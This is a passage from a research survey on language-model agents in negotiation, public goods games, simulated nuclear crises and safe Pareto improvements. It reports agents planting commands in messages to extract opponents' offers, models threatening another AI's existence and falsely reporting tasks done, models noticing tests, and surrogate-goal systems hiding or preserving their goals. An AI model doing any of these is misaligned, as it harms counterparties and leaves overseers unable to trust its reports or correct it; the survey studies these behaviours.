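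Accepting the first offer is harder to defend. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which customers' agents looked for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each agent had to find a business that met all its customer's requirements, then buy at the lowest price it could. When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, those running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total benefit to customers.

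The agents did worse when they had to do their own searching, and worse still when the search returned more results. Increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 cut customers' total gains by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, although GPT-5 was using minimal reasoning. A rational agent would not do worse with more options, because it could ignore the extra ones.

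The models also strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so answering quickly gave businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over offering better quality. Taking the first acceptable offer makes sense when further search takes a lot of time or money, but these agents could send another message for free. Their customers got a worse match, and a business with a better offer missed a sale.

### Training an agent to hold out or to close

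Bergemann and colleagues mostly found that imitation made agents stubborn and reinforcement learning made them agreeable, the opposite of what the 2017 experiment might suggest. They trained two small open models, versions of Qwen3 with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. The models first imitated transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with itself, then practised against GPT-4.1 with reinforcement learning.

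As a seller facing GPT-4.1, the larger model made 97.3 percent of the possible deals before this training, 49.3 percent after imitation and 99.0 percent after reinforcement learning. Imitation taught it to insist on better terms, but they weren't good enough to make up for the lost sales. Before training, it took 39.4 percent of the gains. To break even after losing half its deals, it would have needed about 78 percent, and neither model averaged more than 68 percent as a seller in any price group. Reinforcement learning then brought the larger model's share back to 40.2 percent.

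The two experiments differ in what the agents imitated and what the reward encouraged. Lewis and colleagues found that copying people produced negotiators who compromised too readily, while agents in the DeepSeek transcripts held out for good terms. In the newer experiment, the reward for profit was zero whether an agent walked away or sold at a loss. An agent could earn this reward only by closing a deal, so training favoured closing.

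However, reinforcement learning made the smaller model more likely to sell below its limit when no mutually beneficial deal was possible. In such negotiations with o3-mini, it did so 6.5 percent of the time, up from 0.25 percent after imitation. Bergemann and colleagues suggest penalising such sales directly and training agents against a wider range of partners. A wider range would also have helped the 2017 network, whose practice partner gave it no experience of people who walk away.

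### Friendly agents and forceful ones

Instructions can change how often an agent reaches a deal even when the model stays the same. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents that all used GPT-4o-mini, a small model even at the time. The agents took part in about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease or a job offer.

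Agents with friendlier instructions reached more deals but got less out of each deal on average than other agents did. In the lease and job negotiations, where the parties could concede on one issue to gain on another, the friendlier agents still earned more points overall. Forceful agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but the two sides had less to share in total. Forcefulness had no clear effect on how often agents reached a deal.

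This finding need not conflict with the poor results of Gemini 2.5 Flash as an accommodating buyer, because Vaccaro and colleagues measured warmth by how much the instructions stressed friendliness and empathy, not by how quickly an agent changed its price. An agent can thank the other side, sympathise with its position and still refuse to pay more.

The best all-round agent planned before it negotiated, working out its priorities, an acceptable price range and the point at which it would walk away. It reached agreement 81 percent of the time, one of the highest rates in the competition. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the 94 percent in the price negotiations described above. A failed negotiation is a missed deal only if some terms would have suited both sides.

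Another agent claimed the most value for itself by planting commands in its messages that made its opponents reveal what they would offer, then pushing back whenever they proposed anything worse. This was a security failure by the opponents, since a competent bargainer would not reveal its position on command. The trick also exposed their private information without any of the protection that DiGiovanni and Clifton's conditional disclosure is meant to provide. Opponents rated their dealings with this agent among the least satisfying in the competition, which kept it from winning overall.

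### Do stronger models close more deals?

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade and at what prices, and the agents then negotiated for a week without further human input. In the run whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The unsold items don't show how many deals the agents missed, because some may have been worth more to their owners than to anyone else. The agents also made at least one bad deal, in which an agent bought the employee it represented the same snowboard he already had.

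Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was only $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

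The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals just as fair, and of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to its sales or prices.

In a mixed market, the two extra deals per person may be sales that Haiku agents would otherwise have made, so they don't show that stronger agents create more trade. The run whose deals people carried out used only Opus and produced 186 deals, while the other three runs, two of them mixed, averaged about 199. This is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that replacing Haiku with Opus increased the total.

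The other studies also found that stronger models win larger shares. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times as much total profit as the much older GPT-3.5, even though GPT-3.5 closed more deals than average. Larger Qwen2.5 models got better prices than smaller ones, both as buyers and as sellers.

The evidence on missed deals is mixed. In the experiment by Bergemann and colleagues, buyers that won larger shares also closed more deals, but sellers showed no such pattern. The model o3 closed the most deals in that experiment, both as a buyer and as a seller, but in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues its deal rate as a seller was below average at every budget level. One possible reason is that Bergemann and colleagues gave their agents formal offers and detailed tactics, while Zhu and colleagues left theirs to bargain in conversation.

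Newer models are more capable than all those in these experiments, so they should make fewer outright mistakes. Even o3 broke its own limit in at most 0.1 percent of negotiations. Gemini 2.5 Pro also lost sales by holding out for better terms. A more capable seller might lose fewer this way, as o3 did, but it would still have reason to risk losing a sale whenever it expected the gain from better terms to outweigh that risk.

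## Language-model agents in shared-resource games and simulated crises

When a sale falls through, the buyer and seller usually end up where they started. In other experiments, language-model agents can make one another worse off by free-riding on others' contributions, making threats or starting a war.

### Free-riding on a common fund

In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and divides it equally among the members. The group does best if everyone pays in, but each member does better by paying nothing and still taking a share.

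In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play 15 rounds of such a game. In each round, every agent got 20 tokens, joined one of two groups and decided how many tokens to put into that group's fund, which was then multiplied by 1.6. Members of one group also got another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from the recipient.

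Suppose all seven agents join the group with punishments and each contributes all 20 of its tokens. Each gets 32 back from the fund. If one agent contributes nothing, it keeps its 20 tokens and still gets about 27 from the fund, about 15 more than if it had contributed. But if the other six each spend one token on punishing it, it loses 18. Punishment can therefore make free-riding unprofitable, though each agent would rather leave the punishing to the others.

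The researchers compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. They counted a payment of 5 tokens or less as free-riding.

| Model | Type | Average payment (out of 20) | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 0% |
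| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |

The o1-mini agents earned an average of 39.8 tokens per round, slightly less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed tokens or punished anyone. The GPT-4o agents averaged 48.1.

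People in an earlier version of this experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average and relied mostly on punishment, whereas the models preferred rewards. A reward only transfers tokens from one player to another, and it deters free-riding less than punishment does.

The evidence that reasoning itself caused the free-riding is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Most of the free-riding came from the two o1 models, and o3-mini contributed more on average when it reasoned for longer. The researchers also ran o1-preview and the high-effort o3-mini only once each. Their prompts didn't give the agents a goal, so the results depend partly on the goal each model assumed. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, which is correct for a single round without punishment.

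### Newer models and repeated games

More recent tests suggest that reasoning does not explain why some models cooperate and others don't. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models on four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. When the agents played only once, every model always defected, with or without step-by-step reasoning.

*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) also found less cooperation from newer models. Agents played a version of the prisoner's dilemma without being told whether to be selfish. GPT-4o reached the best joint outcome in 44 percent of games, while GPT-5.4 and three other recent models did so in at most 2 percent. According to game theory, a self-interested player should not cooperate in this game, so the newer models' choices may reflect greater competence as well as less generosity.

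Repeated games produce much more varied behaviour. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models against one another and against simple fixed strategies. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of cooperation than the model's size or reasoning ability.

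If both players know that the tenth round is the last, neither can punish a defection in it, so a self-interested player defects. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 percent of final rounds. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that it failed to apply the reasoning about the last round.

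A company's next model may cooperate much more or less often than its last. Affonso reports that cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3 percent for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. The OpenAI decline depends partly on which models one compares, because the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time.

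Models that cooperated more did not demand noticeably less in bargaining. When models from different companies bargained, their average demands were between 32 and 51 percent of the prize. Two demands of that size usually add up to no more than the whole prize, unlike the two demands for 60 out of 100 described earlier. They can still waste part of the prize, since two agents that each ask for 41 percent leave 18 percent unclaimed. The averages may also hide pairs whose demands added up to more than the prize.

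Adding a moral context to a game doesn't make models behave consistently. EuroSafeAI's *Our Research* summarises MoralSim, which placed nine models in prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games where the ethical choice was not the profitable one. None behaved morally throughout, and their choices depended on the game, the moral framing, the opponent's behaviour and whether the agent's own survival was at risk.

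### Contracts, mediators and reputations

Tewolde and colleagues also changed the rules to see what would make selfish agents cooperate. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

Suppose the players sign a contract under which a lone defector pays 2 to the other player. Like the court-enforced fine described earlier, this makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does.

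A mediator can achieve something similar without payments. It chooses for any player who delegates the decision to it, cooperating if both players delegate and defecting if only one does. Delegating is never worse than choosing alone, and if both players delegate, each gets 2. This is close to Tennenholtz's program, but it uses a trusted third party instead of code that the players can read.

Tewolde and colleagues found that contracts and mediators worked best at getting agents to cooperate. Repeated play also helped, but much less when agents' partners varied. When the researchers simulated populations in which more successful agents became more common, cooperation increased under these rules. So selfish agents can cooperate reliably if someone provides enforcement, as the theory predicts.

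The benefits were smaller in GT-HarmBench, a test of 15 models on 2,009 scenarios about AI risks. EuroSafeAI reports that mediation, contracts and structured communication recovered 14 to 18 percent of the welfare the agents had lost.

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested how Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played against generous and extortionate partners. Their average cooperation score was 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate ones. A partner's reputation influenced the early rounds, but its behaviour mattered more later. The emotions a partner expressed had no significant overall effect on these models.

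Promises are less dependable. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) measured how often nine models broke public promises in ways that hurt both themselves and the group. Average rates across six games ran from 3 percent for GPT-5 to 14 percent for DeepSeek-v3.2. These cases look like mistakes, since self-interest can't explain them.

### When a contract can't cover everything

Contracts can only reward or punish what someone can check. Suppose two agents work on a joint project, and working hard costs an agent 4 but brings 3 to each of them. If both work hard, each gains 2. But each does better by slacking, because its work costs it 4 and brings it only 3. A contract won't change this if the only thing anyone can verify is whether the agents took part.

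Huang and colleagues consider agents that care about the total payoff as well as their own. In the example, working hard lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 but raises the total by 2, so an agent that adds more than half of the total to its own payoff will work hard without a contract.

They prove that a contract that fails to distinguish situations calling for different actions can't avoid some loss among purely self-interested agents. But the proof assumes that under any available contract, the best outcome is sometimes not an equilibrium. The loss follows almost immediately from that assumption, so the important question is how often it holds for real contracts.

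One experiment had language models play a prisoner's dilemma that included hidden effort. Some agents had instructions to maximise their own payoff, some had instructions to maximise the group's total, and some had no instructions about motives. The table gives the share of games that reached the highest total, averaged across five models.

| | Selfish instructions | No such instructions | Instructions to maximise the total |
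|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0% | 9% | 99.5% |
| Written contract without enforcement | 10% | 89% | 100% |
| Contract enforced by code | 39% | 87% | 99.9% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise the gap of about 60 percentage points between selfish and prosocial agents under an enforced contract. Much of that gap comes from the instruction to be selfish, because agents without it came within 13 points of the prosocial ones. These agents did just as well when nobody enforced the contract, even though promises alone shouldn't change what a self-interested player does in a prisoner's dilemma. The near-perfect results in the last column mainly show that models can follow an instruction to maximise the total.

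In a harder test, a fishing game, agents shared a pond where the fish grew back each month, and they could negotiate catch limits. Replacing selfish agents with prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 on average and made the fish stock last about four months longer. Unenforced contracts raised the catch by about 30.

Enforced contracts did not raise the total catch, and they lowered it by about 28 when the fish grew back at a steady rate. The agents set limits far below what the pond could sustain, then rarely changed them. When an enforced contract was provably inefficient, they renegotiated in only 12 percent of rounds. These agents had a binding deal but missed a better one that, in this case, they could have written down.

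Huang and colleagues conclude that developers should build agents that care about others' welfare. They acknowledge that one selfish agent can ruin a prosocial group, and suggest that agents might check one another's code for prosociality before working together. But more cooperation among agents is not always better for people, because agents can collude, as the German petrol stations' pricing algorithms described earlier may have done.

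### Threatening another AI to get a task done

*Coercion and Deception in AI-to-AI Management* (Woodward, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model would threaten another AI without being instructed to. The model worked in a fictional office and needed a small piece of work from an agent called Atlas, which always politely refused. The model could send another message, report that the task was done or report that it had failed.

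The researchers ranked the pressure in each message on a nine-step scale, from rewording the request to threatening Atlas's existence. Each of six models had 30 conversations in each version of the test. In the standard version, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro together threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of their 120 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 together did so in 1 of their 60.

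Several variations helped to show what drove the threats:

- In the standard version, the models could see the scale and rated their own messages. When the researchers hid it, the four non-Anthropic models still made such threats in 109 of 240 conversations.
- Calling the model a manager instead of a peer raised that figure to 166 of 240.
- Giving Atlas a real scheduling conflict made Grok and GPT-5.2 somewhat milder, but Gemini and DeepSeek still threatened it every time.
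- Adding an instruction not to coerce Atlas eliminated these threats from all six models.

One sentence was enough to stop the threats, so the models evidently had other ways to handle the refusal. But the test gives little evidence about whether threats work, because Atlas would have refused whatever the model did. The scenario also stated that Atlas would be shut down if it failed to deliver, so some of the "threats" may have been closer to warnings. Woodward and colleagues did not test whether a model would carry out a threat.

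Favouritism towards related models might explain the difference between companies. Atlas normally ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, so the two Anthropic models always dealt with a model from their own family. EuroSafeAI describes separate research in which models could reliably recognise others from the same family. Grok and Gemini were no gentler when Atlas ran on a copy of themselves, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation, but running Claude with another company's model as Atlas would be a better test.

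Grok and Gemini also each lied about finishing the task in at least 20 of 30 conversations when they had no easy way to report failure. Giving them an easy way to report it reduced this to 0 and 1 out of 30, but did not stop the threats.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Threats were also common, and usually unsuccessful, in a simulation where the opponent could retaliate. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced their intentions and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They moved at the same time, and their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

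In about 650 choices, no model selected any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action they took was returning to the starting position, which they chose 45 times. After a nuclear-level action (a threat or an actual strike), the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. The rate fell to 18 percent when the action was the use of battlefield nuclear weapons or something more severe.

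These figures suggest that nuclear threats were a poor way to win concessions. They don't show that the threats made escalation more likely, because that would require a comparison with similar moments without threats.

The models also misrepresented their intentions, as Fearon would expect. When little was at stake, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. At higher levels of escalation, it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 percent of cases. Its opponents could see this pattern in their records but did not adjust to it.

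Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, usually by holding back while its opponent escalated. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight and was far more willing to use nuclear weapons. But the deadline games also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the storyline. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times a random accident built into the simulation escalated a lesser strike by GPT-5.2.

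Playing against a copy had no consistent effect. When Claude played itself, it used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and the game was over by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Payne takes the Claude game as evidence that credible threats on both sides can speed up a conflict, but each model played itself only once. Like the test with Atlas, these games do not support the hope that near-copies will automatically cooperate.

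It is not clear that the models missed a mutually beneficial deal by refusing to concede. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, and a leader could not make a concession conditional on what the other did that turn. The scenarios also supplied some of the models' motives. In the games about shifting power, the models always reasoned that they should act before the balance changed, but in one of these games, as Claude noted, the scenario had said that the opportunity might not come again. This shows that models can follow the logic of preventive war, but it doesn't show that they would discover that logic if the scenario left it unstated.

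A much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It gave eight models 151 short, expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers, though they recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent.

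GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and in Payne's simulation it used nuclear weapons, at the battlefield level or above, in 64 percent of its games. Part of the difference arises because a long game offers more opportunities to use them. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28 percent of games of that length. The rest of the difference may come from having the model play a leader against an opponent that escalates, instead of giving advice on a single decision.

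### Textbook games, wording and missing options

Language models have probably read a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, so their choices may partly reflect textbook advice. Affonso gave the options neutral labels, but a model could still recognise the game from its payoffs, which were the usual 3, 0, 5 and 1. GT-HarmBench offers some evidence that recognising a game affects a model's choices. According to EuroSafeAI, describing a scenario explicitly in the language of game theory pushed models towards selfish choices. A model that defects when shown a table of payoffs might therefore cooperate when the same conflict comes up in ordinary work.

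Other details of the wording can matter as much. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), older models played a public goods game in English and Vietnamese. Cooperation started at similar levels in both languages but collapsed faster in Vietnamese. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. That difference may reflect real differences in the countries' nuclear policies rather than bias.

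When Jensen and colleagues asked models each escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. DeepSeek's model switched between nuclear and non-nuclear options on 42 percent of the questions. A single game per pairing, as in Payne's matches between copies of a model, is therefore very little evidence of how a model usually behaves.

The stakes are also invented, and models sometimes notice. In 10 of 30 conversations, DeepSeek's visible reasoning contained signs that it recognised the test with Atlas. It tended to make its most serious threats in those conversations, so suspecting a test did not make it behave better. It may have treated the exercise as role-play.

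Finally, a fixed list of options can leave out the deals that matter most. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice. On arms control, where the original options were to cooperate or not, models chose the new option in 14 of 24 answers. In all 14, they proposed cooperating only if the other side did something in return.

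## Safe Pareto improvements: making failed bargains less costly

Contracts, code that others can read and shared standards of fairness can all help two parties reach a deal, but none of them reliably stops the parties from each demanding 60 out of 100. With a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), the parties make the same demands they would have made anyway, but agree beforehand on a less damaging outcome if those demands clash.

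Suppose A and B get nothing if their demands add up to more than 100. They could agree that each will get 20 in that case, even if the other 60 is wasted. As long as the agreement doesn't change their demands, neither can end up worse off, because each gets 20 more when the demands are incompatible and the same as before when they are compatible. An agreement to always split the 100 evenly would not be safe in this sense, because a party that would have demanded and received 60 would lose 10.

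Formally, let *p* be the list of strategies the parties would otherwise have used, one for each party. An SPI is a rule *f* that turns *p* into a new list, *f*(*p*), such that, for every *p* under consideration, every party does at least as well under *f*(*p*) as under *p*. Because this holds for every *p*, and not just for one particular outcome as with an ordinary Pareto improvement, the parties can adopt an SPI without knowing what outcome they would otherwise have reached. DiGiovanni points out that they also don't have to agree on what split would be fair.

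### Surrogate goals

Safe Pareto improvements began as a way of handling threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016. A surrogate goal is a harmless extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will direct threats at that goal instead of at what the agent's owner cares about. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann (2017) gave surrogate goals their name and their standard example, which involves a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across.

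Suppose B demands 10 from A and threatens to destroy a factory worth 100 to A. A gives in 60 percent of the time, and otherwise B carries out the threat and loses 5 by doing so. A expects to lose 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46, and B expects to gain 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4.

A now hands its affairs to an AI system that has the added goal of preventing anyone from making such a sphere. The system gives slightly more weight to preventing the sphere than to protecting the factory, and it is just as likely to pay when B threatens to make one. If making the sphere costs B only 4, B expects to gain 4.4 by threatening to make it, so B does that instead of threatening the factory. A expects to lose only 6, because the sphere does A no harm. B still extorts as much money as before and does slightly better overall, since the surrogate goal removes only the damage from threats that B carries out.

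Baumann wanted surrogate goals to leave threats about as attractive as they were before. If the sphere cost B almost nothing to make, more people would find it worthwhile to threaten A. If it cost B 6, B would go back to threatening the factory. This is difficult to get right because the price of platinum can change and different threateners face different costs. Baumann's follow-up, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, adds that the two sides may not know how attractive each threat is to the other side.

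B must also believe that the system really minds the sphere. Once the system does mind it, it has a reason to hide this, since people who find out can use the sphere to threaten it. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it, or building the goal into an AI system from the start. B might also threaten the factory and the sphere together to increase the pressure. To prevent this, Baumann proposes making the system mind larger spheres more, so that B can increase the pressure without threatening the factory. But if several owners share the factory and each adopts a different surrogate goal, B may still prefer to threaten the factory, because that puts pressure on all of them at once.

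Yudkowsky, who independently considered a similar idea, objected that the new goals would be unstable. A system that hated the spheres would want to protect itself from threats to make them by dropping the goal or adopting another surrogate goal. Baumann replied that the system could also care about keeping its current goals, though he was unsure how to build this in.

An agent may not need to change its goals. DiGiovanni notes that it is enough for A to respond to threats about the sphere as it would to equally credible threats about the factory. An AI system that did this would not spend resources guarding against spheres when nobody has threatened anything.

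### A demand game played by representatives

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) formalized this idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a commission whose judgement it trusts. Each commission chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. An armed country gets a payoff of 5 against an unarmed one, which gets −5, so both commissions will raise an army. If both then demand the desert, they go to war and each country gets −3.

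The two parliaments can improve on this by instructing their commissions not to raise armies and to treat a clash between unarmed leaders as if it were a war. The parliaments could enforce this by paying the commissions according to the middle column below. Each cell lists the first country's payoff first.

| | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions pursue without armies | Real payoffs without armies |
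|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. If they would have shared the desert, they still share it. If they would have gone to war, each country gets 1 instead of −3.

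This argument needs two assumptions about the commissions. The first is that they never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't change how they play. This lets Oesterheld and Conitzer ignore the unarmed options in the original game. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs.

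The parliaments can agree to the SPI without estimating how likely a war is. If they could estimate this, they might not need an SPI. In one equilibrium of the armed game, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, and each country gets 0.75 on average. Two parliaments that expected this could agree that both will refrain, which is worth 1 to each. But if each expects its own commission to win the desert and get 2, no single outcome will satisfy both. They can still agree to the SPI, because a country that would have won the desert still wins it.

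Each country has to make its instructions conditional on the other giving the same ones, since a country that disarmed alone would be invaded. Sometimes one side can bring about an SPI alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, one robot guards a resource it shares with another, because the other would steal it. The second robot's owner can reprogram it not to steal, which makes guarding unnecessary. The owner also adjusts how the robot values its projects, so that the two robots still choose which project to work on as they would have before. Finding SPIs can be hard. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has one under their two assumptions is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it quickly for every large game.

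The second assumption seems more plausible for AI systems than for people. A human commission that knows a quarrel between unarmed leaders is harmless may not fear it as much as a war, even if the commission's pay depends on the outcome. An AI system actually designed to avoid such a quarrel as strongly as a war would behave the same way in both games, but the other side would have to be able to verify this.

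### Simulated wars and renegotiation

Parties can also keep their original goals and change only what happens if bargaining fails. In a simulated conflict, they bargain as before but accept the result of a simulated war if they can't agree. DiGiovanni mentions as historical precedents single combat between champions and "counting coup", in which warriors on the American Plains won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him. As with the draw for an indivisible territory described earlier, something has to hold the loser to the result.

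Program games, in which each player's program can read the other's, allow a more general version. DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems negotiating over the values of a successor. A's original program demands a 50 percent share of those values whatever happens. B's demands 80 percent and sets off a doomsday device if A refuses. Left alone, the two programs would set off the device. The systems instead submit renegotiation programs, which work as follows:

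1. Each program checks whether the other is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, the program follows its original strategy.
2. If both are, they work out what their original strategies would do. A would demand 50 percent and B would demand 80 percent, so the demands clash.
3. Each program proposes a replacement for the resulting disaster. Here, both propose that each system try to take control without using a doomsday device.
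4. If the proposals match, the programs carry them out. Otherwise, they return to their original strategies, and B sets off the device.

A struggle for control is still a bad outcome, but both systems prefer it to the device. They get there without changing their demands, since A always demands 50 percent and B demands 80 percent whether or not A is willing to renegotiate.

### Cheaper conflict can lead to higher demands

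An agent has less reason to avoid a clash if it knows the clash will do it little harm. Suppose B will demand either 20 or 50 out of 100. A can demand 50, which is compatible with both, or gamble on 80, which is compatible only with 20. If a clash leaves both with nothing, demanding 80 is worth 80*q* to A, where *q* is the probability that B demands 20. This is more than 50 only if *q* is above 0.625. If the two have agreed on a fallback that gives each of them 40, demanding 80 is worth 80*q* + 40(1 − *q*), which is more than 50 whenever *q* is above 0.25.

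If *q* is 0.5, A demands 50 without the fallback and 80 with it. Without the fallback, B gets 20 half the time and 50 the other half, for an average of 35. With it, B gets 20 or 40, for an average of 30, so agreeing to the SPI leaves B worse off.

This does not contradict the definition, which compares outcomes for a fixed list of original strategies. If A was going to demand 80 anyway, the fallback can only help B. But here A changed its demand because the fallback existed. Insurers face the same problem, known as moral hazard, when people take more risks because they have insurance.

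DiGiovanni describes two conditions B might insist on before taking part. The first is *participation independence*, which means that A makes the same demand whether or not B takes part. B then cannot lose by taking part. If A demands 80 either way, a clash gives B 40 if it takes part and nothing if it refuses.

The second is *foreknowledge independence*, which means that A makes the same demand as if it had known beforehand that B would not take part. This differs from participation independence because A may choose its demand while unsure whether B will take part. Suppose *q* is 0.5 and A thinks there is a 90 percent chance that B will take part. Demanding 80 is then worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 40 = 58 to A, so A demands 80. This satisfies participation independence, because A's demand doesn't depend on what B actually does. But if A had known that B would refuse, it would have demanded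 50. If B does refuse, they now get nothing half the time, whereas they would not have clashed without the prospect of an SPI.

Foreknowledge independence rules out this kind of backfire but is much harder to guarantee. DiGiovanni considers it an open question whether agents need it, and calls both definitions provisional.

He links the stronger condition partly to an objection by the researcher Vojtech Kovarik, who argues that SPIs work fully as intended only if people and their AI systems behave everywhere else as if SPIs did not exist. Their behavior could change even if nobody decides to be more aggressive. Suppose a company tries out many negotiating agents and keeps those that earn the most. With *q* at 0.5 and no fallback, an agent that always demands 80 earns 40 on average, while one that demands 50 earns 50. With the fallback, the agent that demands 80 earns 60 on average, so the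 company keeps it, and B faces a harder bargainer even though no agent has changed its strategy.

Surrogate goals may suffer less from this problem than renegotiation programs. An AI system that minds the platinum sphere as much as the factory has no reason to bargain more recklessly, because it considers a failed bargain just as bad as before. This works only if the system adopts the goal before anyone sets its demands. An owner who sets them afterwards, knowing that a failed bargain will be harmless, has the same reason as A to gamble.

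Oesterheld also points out what he calls a gap in the justification for surrogate goals and SPIs. In the dispute over the desert, the SPI is better for both countries than telling the commissions to do their best in the original game. But a parliament could instead, for example, order its commission to demand the desert in all circumstances, hoping the other side will give way, and the SPI has not been shown to be better than that. Oesterheld's suggested answer is again to adopt surrogate goals first and decide on other commitments later. Another answer is to find an SPI that works for any original strategy, so that a parliament could add it to whichever plan it likes best.

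### Choosing between rival SPIs

Two parties that both want an SPI may still disagree about which one to use. If A is likely to win a war, it may want a simulated war to settle any clash, while B prefers a coin toss. If each insists on its own proposal, a clash would still lead to real war. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem, and it closely resembles the bargaining problem that SPIs are meant to make less dangerous.

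DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, offer a partial solution. Each renegotiation program specifies a set of acceptable fallbacks instead of a single one. If the two sets overlap, the programs pick a fallback from the overlap that wastes as little as possible. Both programs need to use the same rule to pick it, but the parties have no reason to fight over which rule, because each can adjust its set to get the same result under a different one.

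*Update for readers*, a plainer account of this result, gives an example in which two countries, A and B, can divide a territory worth 100 however they like. A war would cost each of them 50. The worst efficient deal for either country is to concede everything, which is worth 0. A can therefore accept any fallback that gives B exactly 0 and itself 0 or more, and B can do the same with the roles reversed. The only fallback both can accept gives each country 0, which they could achieve by leaving the territory empty instead of going to war.

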